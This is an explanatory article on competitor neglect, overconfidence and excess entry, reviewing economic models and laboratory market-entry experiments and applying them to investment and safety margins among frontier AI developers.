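# Competitor neglect and excess entry among frontier AI developers

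## What competitor neglect and excess entry mean

Competitor neglect is the habit of judging a venture by one's own strengths while giving too little weight to rivals. Psychologists and economists have proposed it as one cause of excess entry, in which more firms enter a market than it can reward. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had thought of starting a firm but did not, and participants in an experiment. They found that all three groups based their decisions mainly on how competent they thought they were, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. The research began with ordinary businesses, but it bears on AI because several companies are competing to build the most capable models, and a company that feels pressed by rivals may spend less time making its models safe.

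Discovery Loop is a recent example of such a company. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three other long-time Google researchers. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on December 2 that the company had raised $1.2 billion, had a founding team of 43 people and was already running experiments on the scale of much larger organizations. It aims to build AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

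If a dozen other teams raised money on much the same reasoning, neither failure nor confidence alone would show that one of them had misjudged its rivals. A one-in-twenty chance of winning justifies spending $1.2 billion if winning is worth more than $24 billion, and nineteen out of twenty such bets lose. A confident team may also be right, since some team has to be the best. HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) quotes Dean's post, which describes the team as "at least 10x as productive per person" as what its members have seen elsewhere. This claim about relative position may be true. To call it a misjudgment, one would have to know how productive the rivals were and whether Dean expected them to stay that way.

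Beliefs that people wrote down beforehand are better evidence, especially if they can be added up. If only one of the thirteen teams can end up in the lead and each puts its own chance at a quarter, their estimates total 3.25, while accurate estimates could total at most 1. At least some of the teams are too hopeful, though the total doesn't show which ones.

### Four errors about rivals

In *eBay's Crowded Evenings*, Simonsohn (2010) uses "competition neglect" to mean the tendency to choose whatever would be most profitable if there were no competitors. At least four different mistakes can lead to that choice.

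| Error | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Undercounting rivals | Expecting fewer competitors than will in fact appear | A cook opens a restaurant in a busy district and discovers that three others have signed leases on the same street |
| Overplacement | Ranking oneself higher relative to others than the facts warrant | A student guesses that she came top of the class when half the class beat her |
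| Reference group neglect | Forgetting that the others who chose to compete also did so because they think they are good | The fastest runner at a small school expects to win a regional final in which every finalist is the fastest at some school |
| Response neglect | Forgetting that rivals will react to the same opportunity, or to one's own move, by investing or speeding up | A farmer plants more onions after a year of high prices, and so does every neighbor who saw the same prices |

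*Beating the odds in market entry* (Horn, Lovallo and Viguerie, 2005) describes business cases that fit three of the four errors. In a case of undercounting, British Satellite Broadcasting outbid Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television in 1988 for the right to broadcast from a new British satellite. Murdoch found another satellite that could reach Britain, and Sky went on the air 13 months before British Satellite Broadcasting. The company's treasurer said that the news "took everybody by surprise", although Murdoch had just been bidding against it for the same market. The brewer Anheuser-Busch showed response neglect when it moved into snacks and underestimated how Frito-Lay would react to a threat to Doritos. EMI, a music company whose researcher invented the CAT scanner, overrated its ability to sell medical equipment against General Electric and Siemens, and left the business after substantial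 losses. The EMI case comes closest to overplacement, though it also involved ignorance of a new trade. Horn and colleagues picked these cases knowing how they ended, so the cases illustrate the errors but don't show how common they are.

The evidence for reference group neglect comes from the laboratory, where participants in Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) made too little allowance for opponents who had volunteered on the strength of their skill. A standard case of response neglect is dry bulk shipping. Greenwood and Hanson's *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015) explains the industry's booms and busts with a model in which shipowners "partially neglect" the ships that their competitors will order in response to the same high earnings. The owners overpay, the fleet grows too large and returns disappoint. Established firms can overinvest in this way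 even if no new company enters, so the question about AI concerns the size of investments as well as the number of companies.

### Overestimation, and why the errors come apart

Overestimation means thinking one's absolute performance is better than it is, regardless of how others perform. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give the example of a student who believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when he answered three. Similarly, an AI company that promises a model for June and delivers it in December has overestimated itself. If all its rivals slip by a year, it still finishes ahead of them and may not have ranked itself too high.

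The two mistakes often run in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they pull both guesses toward what they expected beforehand, and pull the guess about others further. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores 9. A typical participant feels that it went well, but discounts that feeling a little and guesses 8 for herself. She has no such feeling about the others and guesses 7 for them. She has therefore underestimated her own score but overplaced herself relative to the others. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, the same reasoning leads her to guess perhaps 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself.

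In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) found this pattern when they gave 160 people two ten-question quizzes, one easy and one hard. On the hard quiz, participants averaged 1.86 correct answers and thought they had 4.13, yet they placed themselves below average. On the easy quiz, they averaged 7.32 and thought they had 6.08.

Building a leading AI model is hard, so on this account most people who considered it should feel inferior to the competition and stay out. Those who enter anyway are a self-selected group. Cain and colleagues let participants choose which quiz to compete on for a prize, and those who chose a hard quiz tended to think they were better at it than others, some with good reason. In an earlier run of the experiment, the 53 people who chose the hard quiz believed they had beaten the average by about half a point, and they had actually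 beaten it by about 0.6. Entrants who believe they are above average are mistaken only if the belief is false, or if they forget that their competitors also chose to enter and so differ on average from people in general.

The same experiments separate undercounting from overplacement. In that earlier run, participants expected 59% of the others to pick the easy quiz, and 67% (107 of 160) did. They undercounted somewhat, but they knew which contest would be crowded, and most of them joined it anyway. Entrants to the easy contest could expect to win $2.52 on average, against $5.09 in the hard one. In the second run, Cain and colleagues had half the participants estimate everyone else's scores and choices before choosing for themselves. About 65% of them picked the easy quiz, nearly the same as the 64% of those who chose first. Cain and colleagues suggest that people do not so much neglect the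 competition as "think they are better than the competition".

A company can therefore monitor every rival and still rank itself too high. Proof that an AI developer tracks its competitors' releases and hiring would be evidence against undercounting and, to some extent, against response neglect, but not against overplacement.

### The inside view and the outside view

The usual explanation for competitor neglect comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo, who argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers treat each problem as unique. Decision makers take an inside view, forecasting from their own plans and from scenarios of how those plans will unfold, and they neglect the statistics of similar cases. An outside view starts with how a group of comparable past projects, called a reference class, turned out.

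Their best-known illustration, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, is about a team that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that the present team was slightly below average in resources and potential. He already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

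Kahneman has since cautioned in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's figures in this one case were surely accurate by luck. The general argument for the outside view is that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to find roughly where the answer lies.

A company taking the inside view easily overlooks its rivals, because its plan is mostly about itself. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* calls competitor neglect "a manifestation of the inside view" and names AI software among the markets where leaders are especially prone to it, though it offers no data for that. This explanation fits undercounting and response neglect well, but it fits overplacement less well, since Cain and colleagues directed people's attention to their competitors and this made no difference. Moore and Healy's account doesn't depend on faulty attention, because people who know less about others than about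 themselves will misrank themselves even if they reason correctly from what they know. Better information about rivals should help if people lack it, but a company taking the inside view might already have the information and never consult it, as the curriculum team did.

An AI developer that wanted to take the outside view would also have to choose which past cases to compare itself with. Horn and colleagues estimate that about four market entries fail for every one that succeeds. They recommend collecting at least five similar entries, including failures, and looking to other industries when the market is new. Frontier AI could be compared to early search engines, drug development or railway building, and each comparison may give different odds of success. A founder who rejects a discouraging comparison may be relying too much on the inside view, or may be right that the case is different.

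### How many entrants are too many

Excess entry means more entrants than a stated benchmark allows, and two benchmarks are in use. Private break-even is the number of companies at which the last entrant can expect to just cover its costs, including what its investors could have earned elsewhere. The social optimum is the number at which one more company would bring society no net benefit.

Either of the two numbers can be the larger. An entrant that wins customers from a rival gains revenue, while society may gain little. On the other hand, an entrant may make discoveries that others copy, or force prices down, and collect none of the benefit itself. A field can be profitable for every company in it and still have too many companies for everyone else's good, particularly if accidents harm people who are neither customers nor investors. Competitor neglect bears most directly on the private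 break-even number, because companies that judged their rivals correctly would have no financial reason to exceed it.

Outsiders can seldom work out at what point a young AI company would break even. HedgeCo notes, for example, that Discovery Loop disclosed no valuation and has said little about what it will sell.

### From misjudged rivals to thinner precautions

A frontier developer is a company that trains, or was funded to train, general-purpose AI models near the best available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clear cases. The definition excludes chipmakers and companies that only build products on other developers' models. Discovery Loop is a borderline case because its stated goals lie in science and engineering, and whether it qualifies depends largely on how general its models prove to be. The definition includes companies that raised money to train such models but failed, because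 a theory of excess entry is largely about them.

A developer's safety margin is the precautions it takes beyond the minimum it needs to release a model. Signs of this margin include the time spent on testing, the staff and computing power devoted to safety, and willingness to delay a release. None of these measures safety itself. A developer may test for fewer weeks because its tests have improved. New laws can also raise the minimum, so a developer's margin can shrink even as it takes more precautions.

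The worry about competitor neglect in AI combines three claims: developers misjudge their rivals, this misjudgment leads too many of them to enter or leads them to invest too much, and the excess entry or investment leads them to take fewer precautions. The last step often takes the form of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others do.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Developers might misjudge their rivals without overcrowding the field, because investors refuse to fund most of them or because focusing on themselves keeps some people out as well as drawing others in. In the study by Moore and colleagues, non-founders had looked mainly at their own shortcomings and paid as little attention to the competition as founders had. Too many developers might also enter despite judging their rivals accurately, if the prize is big enough or society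 bears part of the cost. Developers in a crowded field might still keep their precautions, because customers demand them or the law requires them.

The first link is in some tension with the last. Companies in a race to the bottom watch each other closely, and a developer that completely ignored its rivals would have no reason to hurry because of them. Overplacement is compatible with close attention to rivals, but its effect on precautions is not obvious, because a developer that wrongly believes it is well ahead might test for longer. The third link is also not enough to infer the first two. A developer that cuts its testing from three months to one may be responding to a rival it has judged correctly, or may simply need the revenue.

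## How too many firms can enter without misjudging anyone

Firms can overcrowd a market even if each has counted its rivals correctly and judged accurately how it compares with them. Economists have described several ways ordinary incentives cause this. Anyone who blames a crowded field on competitor neglect has to show that these incentives don't already explain it.

### Business stealing

When a third bakery opens in a town that already has two, it sells some bread that nobody would otherwise have bought, but most of its customers come from the other bakeries. The newcomer counts all its sales as revenue, while the town gains only from the extra bread and any fall in prices. The town also has to pay for a third oven.

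Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect and work out when it leads to too much entry. In their model, identical firms first decide whether to pay a set-up cost. Those that pay it then compete, and entry continues until one more firm would lose money. Mankiw and Whinston compare the resulting number of firms with the number that a planner would choose if the planner could limit entry but could not control what the firms did afterwards. With N firms in the market, one more changes total welfare by

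entrant's profit + N × (price − marginal cost) × change in each firm's output

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If firms charge more than that, and each sells less once another enters, everything after the plus sign is negative. An entrant that just breaks even therefore leaves society worse off, so free entry brings in too many firms even though none has made a mistake.

Mankiw and Whinston model a market with a straight-line demand curve, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. They calculate that seven firms enter when three would be best, 13 when five would be best and 26 when eight would be best. The waste is proportionally smaller, at 7.8%, 5.2% and 3.8% of the most that the market could yield before set-up costs. It is much larger if the firms behave as a cartel and keep the price at the monopoly level. A single firm would then serve customers just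 as well, but others keep entering until the firms' combined set-up costs use up the whole monopoly profit.

These results hold for firms that sell the same product. If products differ, an entrant adds variety that customers value but don't fully pay for, and Mankiw and Whinston show that this can outweigh business stealing and leave too few firms. If entry helps rivals instead of hurting them, there are always too few firms, as *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) confirms. Frontier AI probably combines these effects. Developers compete for many of the same customers, but their models differ, and the research they publish is useful to other developers. Mankiw and Whinston also prove that the waste from excess entry disappears as set-up costs approach zero, provided competition drives prices down to marginal cost. Frontier AI is far from that case because training a leading model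 is so expensive.

Waste from excess entry is difficult to measure in a real industry. One of the first attempts, *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, used data on stations, listening and advertising prices in 135 American cities. The researchers could not observe what stations cost to run, so they inferred it by assuming free entry, meaning that stations open as long as they can expect to cover their costs. Because this method assumes that entrants have good judgment, a study of this kind can estimate how much waste entry causes but cannot detect whether the entrants were biased.

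### Races for a single prize

Competition in research can be wasteful because the reward may go only to whoever finishes first. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models a race in which each firm can bring forward its expected date of success by spending more. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total effort. A firm that spends more therefore lowers every other firm's chance, but it has no reason to take this into account, so each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together. Too many firms also enter. If research has a minimum worthwhile scale, the number of entrants is finite, but firms keep entering until expected profit falls to zero. Economists call this rent dissipation because the firms spend the value of the prize on trying to win it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) likewise found that competition in research can lead to wasteful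 duplication.

In a simple example, n firms compete for a prize of 100. Each pays 10 to enter and succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The prize goes to a firm that succeeds, chosen at random if several do. The chance that at least one firm succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n, so each firm's expected winnings are 100(1 − 0.8^n)/n. The nth entrant adds only 20 × 0.8^(n−1) to the firms' combined expected winnings, because its success matters only if the other n − 1 firms all fail.

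| Firms | What the last entrant adds | What each firm can expect to win | Expected profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 9.6 | −3.4 |
| 14 | 1.1 | 6.8 | −44.4 |

The fourth firm adds slightly more than its cost of 10 and the fifth adds less, so the best number is four. But the fifth firm still enters because it can expect to win 13.4, some of which the other four would otherwise have won. Entry stops at eight firms because a ninth could expect to win only 9.6. That is twice the best number, and most of the possible profit is lost even though every firm judged its chances correctly.

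Now suppose each firm overestimates its expected winnings by 50%, about the error a firm would make if it expected 7 rivals and met 13. Fourteen firms enter, and each loses about 3.2 on average.

An outsider who saw only the firms' results could hardly tell which field was which, because each firm has about a 90% chance of winning nothing in the field of eight and about a 93% chance in the field of 14. The firms' own estimates of their chances of winning would distinguish the fields. The eight accurate estimates add up to 0.83, while the 14 inflated estimates add up to 1.43, which is more than the maximum possible total of 1.

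Whether even 14 firms are too many depends on how much success is worth to everyone else. If it is worth 300 to society, of which the winner collects only 100, the best number is nine. The eight unbiased firms are then one too few, and 14 is still far too many. If success is worth 1,000, the best number is 14. The 14 overoptimistic firms would lose 44 between them, but society would be 64 better off than with the eight unbiased firms, even after counting that loss. Harm to outsiders lowers the best number. If success is worth 300 but each entrant also exposes the public to an expected loss of 5, the best number is seven.

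Some commentators make a similar argument about AI. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) contends that private firms naturally underinvest in AI because so many of its benefits go to others, and that the American stock market bubble makes up for this. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles driven by innovation can bring real benefits if shareholders rather than lenders finance them. Both arguments depend on how large the wider benefits are compared with the wider harms, which evidence that investors were too optimistic would not settle.

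### Long shots, borrowed money and learning by entering

A new business may also be a gamble with a small chance of a very large payoff, like the one-in-twenty bet on a company such as Discovery Loop. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* reviews this explanation and notes that it is hard to refute, because one can nearly always suppose a prize large enough to have justified the attempts that failed. Failures are also easy to overcount. Hogarth and Karelaia cite research in which about half of new American firms closed within four years, but the owners of about a third of those considered the business successful when it closed.

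Limited liability makes long shots more attractive. The owners of a company can lose no more than they put in, however much it owes or whatever damage it does. Suppose each firm in the example borrows half of its entry cost, only a winner repays the 5 it borrowed, and lenders charge nothing for the risk. Eighteen firms would then enter, even though all of them judged their chances accurately. Lenders who understood the odds would demand about 48 from a winner in return for their 5, and the number of entrants would fall back to eight. Limited liability therefore leads to excess entry when lenders charge too little or someone else guarantees the loans. It can also do so when the losses fall on people who never agreed to lend anything, such as accident victims.

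A firm may also enter to find out whether it is any good. Suppose a trial costs 3 and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a promising approach, which would cost another 20 to develop and bring in 40. The trial is worth 1 on average, because the firm can stop if the result is bad. Four out of five firms that follow this plan will quit, and none of them will have made a mistake. If the same firm had to commit the whole 23 in advance, it would expect to lose 15. Founders who raise money in stages can also stop early, and one who closes after the first stage may have planned for that.

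Learning can also keep firms out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that AI firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost, which can leave too few firms in the market. A firm has more reason to enter if it needs to find out how good its own team is, because it cannot learn that by watching others.

### Why those who enter look overconfident

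People can misjudge their own abilities even if they don't overestimate them on average. Hogarth and Karelaia show that these random errors are enough to produce both failed businesses and entrants who seem overconfident. In their model, each potential entrepreneur estimates their own skill, and these estimates are correct on average, though many are too high or too low. A business succeeds if its founder's skill is above a threshold, which is higher in markets with room for fewer businesses. People enter if the expected payoff is positive, given their own estimate and how reliable such estimates usually are.

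Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each version of the model. In one version, only the most skilled 16% could succeed, and the correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.5. Only 1.4% of people entered, and 37.5% of those failed. About 93% of entrants had overestimated their skill, and entrants' estimates were on average 1.3 standard deviations too high. The population as a whole had no bias, but people who happened to overestimate their skill were more likely to enter.

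Entrants looked overconfident even when the population was underconfident. When Hogarth and Karelaia lowered everyone's estimates by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, far fewer people entered, but 22.4% of those who did still failed, and their estimates were still 0.8 standard deviations too high. This happens mainly in markets with room for few entrants. When 69% of people had enough skill to succeed, entrants from an equally underconfident population underestimated themselves. Frontier AI resembles the tighter market more closely, since few companies can lead it at once. Its founders would probably overrate themselves even if everyone who considered founding a lab, including the engineers and investors who decided against it, were accurate on average.

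Hogarth and Karelaia used the same reasoning to question Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, in which more people entered a contest when a test of skill decided the ranking than when chance did. Someone with even a rough idea of her skill may have good reason to enter a small contest that she would avoid if the ranking were random. Higher entry in the contest of skill is therefore not enough to show overconfidence.

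Selection can explain why founders rate their skill too highly, but not why the odds they give are better than their results, unless they fail to discount their impressions. In the version of the model without bias, entrants do discount them. With a correlation of 0.5, someone whose impression puts her 2.4 standard deviations above average should expect to be about 1.2 above, and she decides whether to enter on that basis. If asked, these entrants would give chances of success that on average matched how often they succeeded. But Hogarth and Karelaia cite a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which a third were certain that they would succeed, a level of certainty that random error and sensible discounting could hardly produce.

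Hogarth and Karelaia also argue against welcoming overconfidence on the grounds that it leads more people to try. In the tight market, going from a very underconfident population to a very overconfident one lowered the share of people who stayed out but would have succeeded from 15.8% to 12.8% of those who stayed out, while the failure rate among entrants rose from 22.4% to 55.1%. Better self-knowledge reduced both rates. In a population with no bias, raising the correlation between estimated and true skill from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the share of missed successes from 15.2% to 10.4% and the failure rate from 37.5% to 8.0%. Their model leaves out benefits to anyone other than the entrepreneurs, so it does not rule out the case in which success is worth 1,000 to society and the overhopeful firms are useful.

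### The BIS model of AI investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper published on July 14, 2026, applies contest theory to the AI build-out. In its model, firms commit capital in the hope of winning one of a few dominant positions. Each dollar a firm invests improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, but the firm ignores the second effect. This is Loury's mechanism with several winners instead of one, and the excess takes the form of larger investments rather than more firms.

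Rungcharoenkitkul then accounts for how firms pay for the race. They borrow and use circular financing, in which a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab and the lab commits to buying its chips or computing power. AI hardware has few other uses, so firms forced to sell it in a downturn get low prices, and their losses grow with their debts. The rush to commit money early to gain a head start makes a bust more likely. A larger boom ends in a deeper bust, and one firm's failure can spread to others through the stakes and contracts that connect them.

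Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's parameters to fit data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the conservative baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the level best for society, so about a third of the spending is excess. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales, investment rises to around three times that level and two-thirds of the spending is excess. In that case, new computing capacity does more to take revenue from rivals and less to serve new customers.

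The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same kind of model to study investment commitments of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. It compares a scenario in which AI firms earn the full revenue they hoped for with one in which productivity is 50% lower and part of the financing unwinds. As competition drives investment up, the sector's surplus after investment costs and debt payments shrinks, and it could turn negative in the lower-productivity scenario.

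The over-investment comes from the structure of the contest, so it doesn't require any firm to undercount its rivals or overrate itself. The IDEAS database's reference list for *The AI investment race* includes Loury, Mankiw and Whinston, and a study of contests with several winners, but no research on overconfidence. Firms do need to believe that a few companies will eventually dominate the market, and the BIS report suggests that this belief may partly drive the race. But a company can believe this without expecting to be one of those few.

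The calibration shows how large the excess would be if firms were in this kind of contest, but it does not test whether they are. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul stating the same condition, "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions", and acknowledging that potential demand for AI is "clearly vast". The estimate also doubles with a change in the elasticity of demand, which nobody can know well for products this new, and it depends on how long a lead lasts. A report by RAND, an American research organization, distinguishes early leads in AI that become lasting dominance from those that prove temporary. If most leads are temporary, firms have less to win by spending early, and the contest is a weaker explanation for their spending.

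The figure of 1.5 is also measured against the social optimum, which firms can exceed and still break even, as the eight firms in the example do. Competitor neglect might push investment higher still, but Rungcharoenkitkul did not design the calibration to separate the effect of neglect from that of the contest.

A very different model can account for the same spending. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) observe that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Assuming the investment is rational, they infer that the firms expect a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* notes that this result needs strong assumptions about market power, the probability of booms and the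 cost of adjusting investment. The result also depends on the firms' judgment being sound. If they are too optimistic about their rivals or anything else, the inferred boom will be too large.

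## Laboratory games of market entry

Company accounts rarely show whether a firm misjudged its rivals or followed its incentives, because both can lead to the same spending. In a laboratory game, researchers know how many entrants can profit and can ask players how many rivals they expect. They can then tell whether players enter because they expect few rivals or because they expect to beat them.

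### The basic game

In a common version of the game, about 20 people decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to enter a market. The experimenter announces its capacity, c. Anyone who stays out receives a fixed sum, k, and each entrant receives

k + r × (c − E)

where E is the number of entrants and r is how much each extra entrant costs the others. Entering pays better than staying out if fewer than c people enter, and worse if more than c do. At exactly c, nobody could gain by switching. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice.

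The rules of market entry games don't determine which players should enter, yet the number who do is usually close to the market's capacity. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) recounts that Kahneman wrote in 1988 that this "looks like magic", and that Amnon Rapoport and his collaborators found it in experiments in the 1990s.

The coordination is fairly robust. *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* (Seale and Olson, 2001) found that it was hardly affected when capacity was uncertain or players differed. Coordination did get worse when the experiment included legitimation, where the first firms of a new kind make the business more credible and so make entry easier for later ones. Frontier AI may have worked this way, since the first successful chatbots probably made it easier for later developers to raise money. In such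 a market, the number of entrants could be too high or too low simply because nobody can tell when one more firm stops helping the others and starts hurting them.

Laferrière and colleagues say the basic game leaves out two other features of real markets, where success usually depends on skill and a few winners often take most of the reward.

### Camerer and Lovallo's experiment

Camerer and Lovallo brought skill into the game in their 1999 study. They ran eight sessions of 12 to 16 people. Every player started a round with $10 and learned that the market had a capacity of 2, 4, 6 or 8. Entrants ranked within capacity shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks. With a capacity of 2, for example, the top entrant won $33 and the second won $17. All other entrants lost their $10, and players who stayed out kept theirs.

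Each player played 12 rounds with ranks assigned by chance and 12 with ranks based on skill. The skill test was a set of puzzles in the first two sessions and a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Players learned their ranks only after making all their decisions. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general taste for gambling should have affected both equally.

If at least c players enter, the entrants as a group earn

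50 − 10 × (E − c)

dollars. They break even when five more people enter than the market has room for. With a capacity of 4 and nine entrants, the four winners gain $50 between them and the five losers lose $50.

Entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round when chance decided the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did. By the formula, the number of entrants exceeded capacity by about 3.3 under chance and 5.2 under skill.

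Camerer and Lovallo recruited people for half the sessions with an ordinary invitation. For the other half, the invitation said that earnings would depend on performance at trivia, so people who thought they were good at it could volunteer. In these self-selected sessions, entrants together made an average of $13.96 in chance rounds and lost $13.13 in skill rounds. In the ordinary sessions, they made $19.79 in chance rounds and $10.83 in skill rounds. Skill rounds therefore drew about 0.9 more entrants than chance rounds in the ordinary sessions and about 2.7 more in the self-selected ones.

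The ordinary sessions did not have too many entrants relative to private break-even. Players held back when chance decided the ranks, and less so when skill did. In the self-selected sessions, entry exceeded break-even by more than one player a round, which is why Camerer and Lovallo concluded that volunteers forget that the other players are volunteers too. Hogarth and Karelaia's objection that a skilled player has good reason to prefer a contest of skill is weaker here. Players who made random errors about their skill and allowed for them sensibly would not keep entering a contest in which entrants as a group lost money, unless they enjoyed playing.

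Camerer and Lovallo also paid players to forecast how many people would enter each round. In the skill rounds, the forecasts were only about half an entrant too low. An extra half an entrant lowers group profit by $5, but group profit was more than $18 lower in the skill rounds than in the chance rounds, and $27 lower in the self-selected sessions. Undercounting rivals therefore explains at most a small part of the drop in profit.

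The forecasts also show what each player expected the average entrant to earn. A player who forecasts F entrants in a market with capacity c expects them to make an average of (50 − 10 × (F − c)) / F dollars each. If she expects ten entrants in a market with a capacity of 4, she expects them to lose an average of $1. If she enters anyway, she presumably thinks she will do better than the others. Cain and colleagues conclude that players expected to gain while the other entrants lost. The main error was overplacement, which reference group neglect made worse in the sessions for volunteers.

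### A replication that failed

The last six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions, including all the self-selected ones, had only male participants. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women overall. Their first experiment, with 118 people in New Zealand, followed the original closely but used computer mazes in place of the puzzles. Their second, with 112 people in the Czech Republic, replaced trivia, which may favor men, with a test of adding numbers, on which earlier research had found no difference between the sexes.

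The table gives the entrants' combined profit per round. Danková and Servátka's second experiment paid in Czech crowns, and the table shows those amounts divided by ten so that the winners share 50 in every row.

| Experiment | Invitation | Profit under chance | Profit under skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | Ordinary | 19.79 | 10.83 | 8.96 |
| Camerer and Lovallo | Skill announced | 13.96 | −13.13 | 27.09 |
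| Danková and Servátka, first | Ordinary | 25.21 | 23.75 | 1.46 |
| Danková and Servátka, first | Skill announced | 33.33 | 28.54 | 4.79 |
| Danková and Servátka, second | Ordinary | 26.04 | 21.04 | 5.00 |
| Danková and Servátka, second | Skill announced | 21.04 | 20.42 | 0.63 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between chance and skill across all its sessions. When Danková and Servátka dropped the two maze sessions from the first experiment, a weak effect in the original direction appeared (p = 0.084). Having too few players does not seem to explain the failure to replicate. In the first experiment, the overall difference was about $3 a round, and the reported test implies a margin of error of roughly $5 either way, which excludes the original difference of $18. Entrants as a group also made money in 76 of the 96 skill rounds in the first experiment and 69 of 96 in the second,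 so there was little excess entry to explain.

In the first experiment, self-selection reduced entry, the opposite of its effect in the original study. Players entered 38% of the time in the self-selected sessions and 44% in the ordinary ones. The drop came from women, whose entry rate fell from 43% to 27%, while men's rose slightly, from 45% to 48%. The women had good reason to enter less often, because the self-selected men scored higher than they did on the quiz. In the second experiment, self-selection made no significant difference to entry.

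Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding doesn't hold in groups of both sexes. Their regressions suggest that the mix of sexes only partly explains the result, because betting on skill raised men's entry no more than women's in either experiment. Adding women to the sample can't explain why the men showed no clear effect, unless men behave differently in all-male groups.

The players' scores suggest another explanation for the result on self-selection. In both experiments, the people who signed up knowing that skill would count scored no better than the others, so their rivals had no extra strength for them to overlook. Camerer and Lovallo did not publish their players' scores, so readers can't tell whether their volunteers were any stronger. People who start AI labs have gone through much more demanding selection than volunteers who answered an email about trivia. They therefore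 have more strength in their rivals to overlook, though neither study shows that they overlook it.

The players' forecasts of entry were accurate in all three experiments. In New Zealand, players expected an average of 6.23 entrants in the skill rounds, and 6.26 entered. In the Czech Republic, they expected 7.31, and 7.53 entered. The evidence that people overplace themselves in these games is mixed, but they consistently predict well how many rivals will enter.

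### Easy and hard contests

How hard the test is may help explain why some experiments find excess entry and others don't. *Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) built on Camerer and Lovallo's design but varied the test's difficulty. According to Laferrière and colleagues' summary, betting on skill produced excess entry when the test was easy but not when it was hard. The experiment that Moore and colleagues ran alongside their interviews with founders also found that easy contests attracted too many people.

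Most people in Cain and colleagues' study chose to compete in an easy quiz rather than a hard one, and many hurt their chances by doing so. In the first experiment, 74 of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz would have had better prospects in the hard one. Only 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz would have done better to switch.

Cain and colleagues also varied the prizes. For half the players, the easy quiz carried a $90 prize and the hard quiz $45, and for the other half the prizes were reversed. A sensible split would have put two-thirds of players in the quiz with the larger prize. When the easy quiz had the larger prize, 70% chose it, close to that share. When it had the smaller prize, 64% still chose it, nearly twice the one-third who should have. Players expected others to respond to the prizes but hardly did so themselves. Much of the excess entry in this experiment therefore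 came from people choosing the contest they felt good at, regardless of the prize.

In the second experiment, players could also decline both contests. Only 15% did, and they rated themselves below average on both quizzes. Players who entered the easy contest overplaced themselves. They thought they had beaten the average score of everyone who took the quiz by about 0.6 points, but they had beaten it by less than 0.1. Those who entered the hard contest were, if anything, too modest by the same comparison, since they thought they were ahead by about 0.2 points and were actually ahead by about 0.4.

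Most people see building a frontier AI model as difficult, like the hard quiz, because it takes scarce chips, rare expertise and a lot of money. An engineer who has never trained a large model would probably expect others to be better at it. If potential founders all thought this way, there would be too few AI developers.

By contrast, someone who has already trained such a model at Google or OpenAI has seen her own work succeed and knows less about how well people at other companies would do. On Moore and Healy's account, she will tend to overplace herself, just as people do after an easy quiz. Since outsiders mostly don't enter, former employees of leading labs may make up a large share of entrants. The experiments would then predict too many entrants from this small group and too few from outside it, and the total could be too high or too low.

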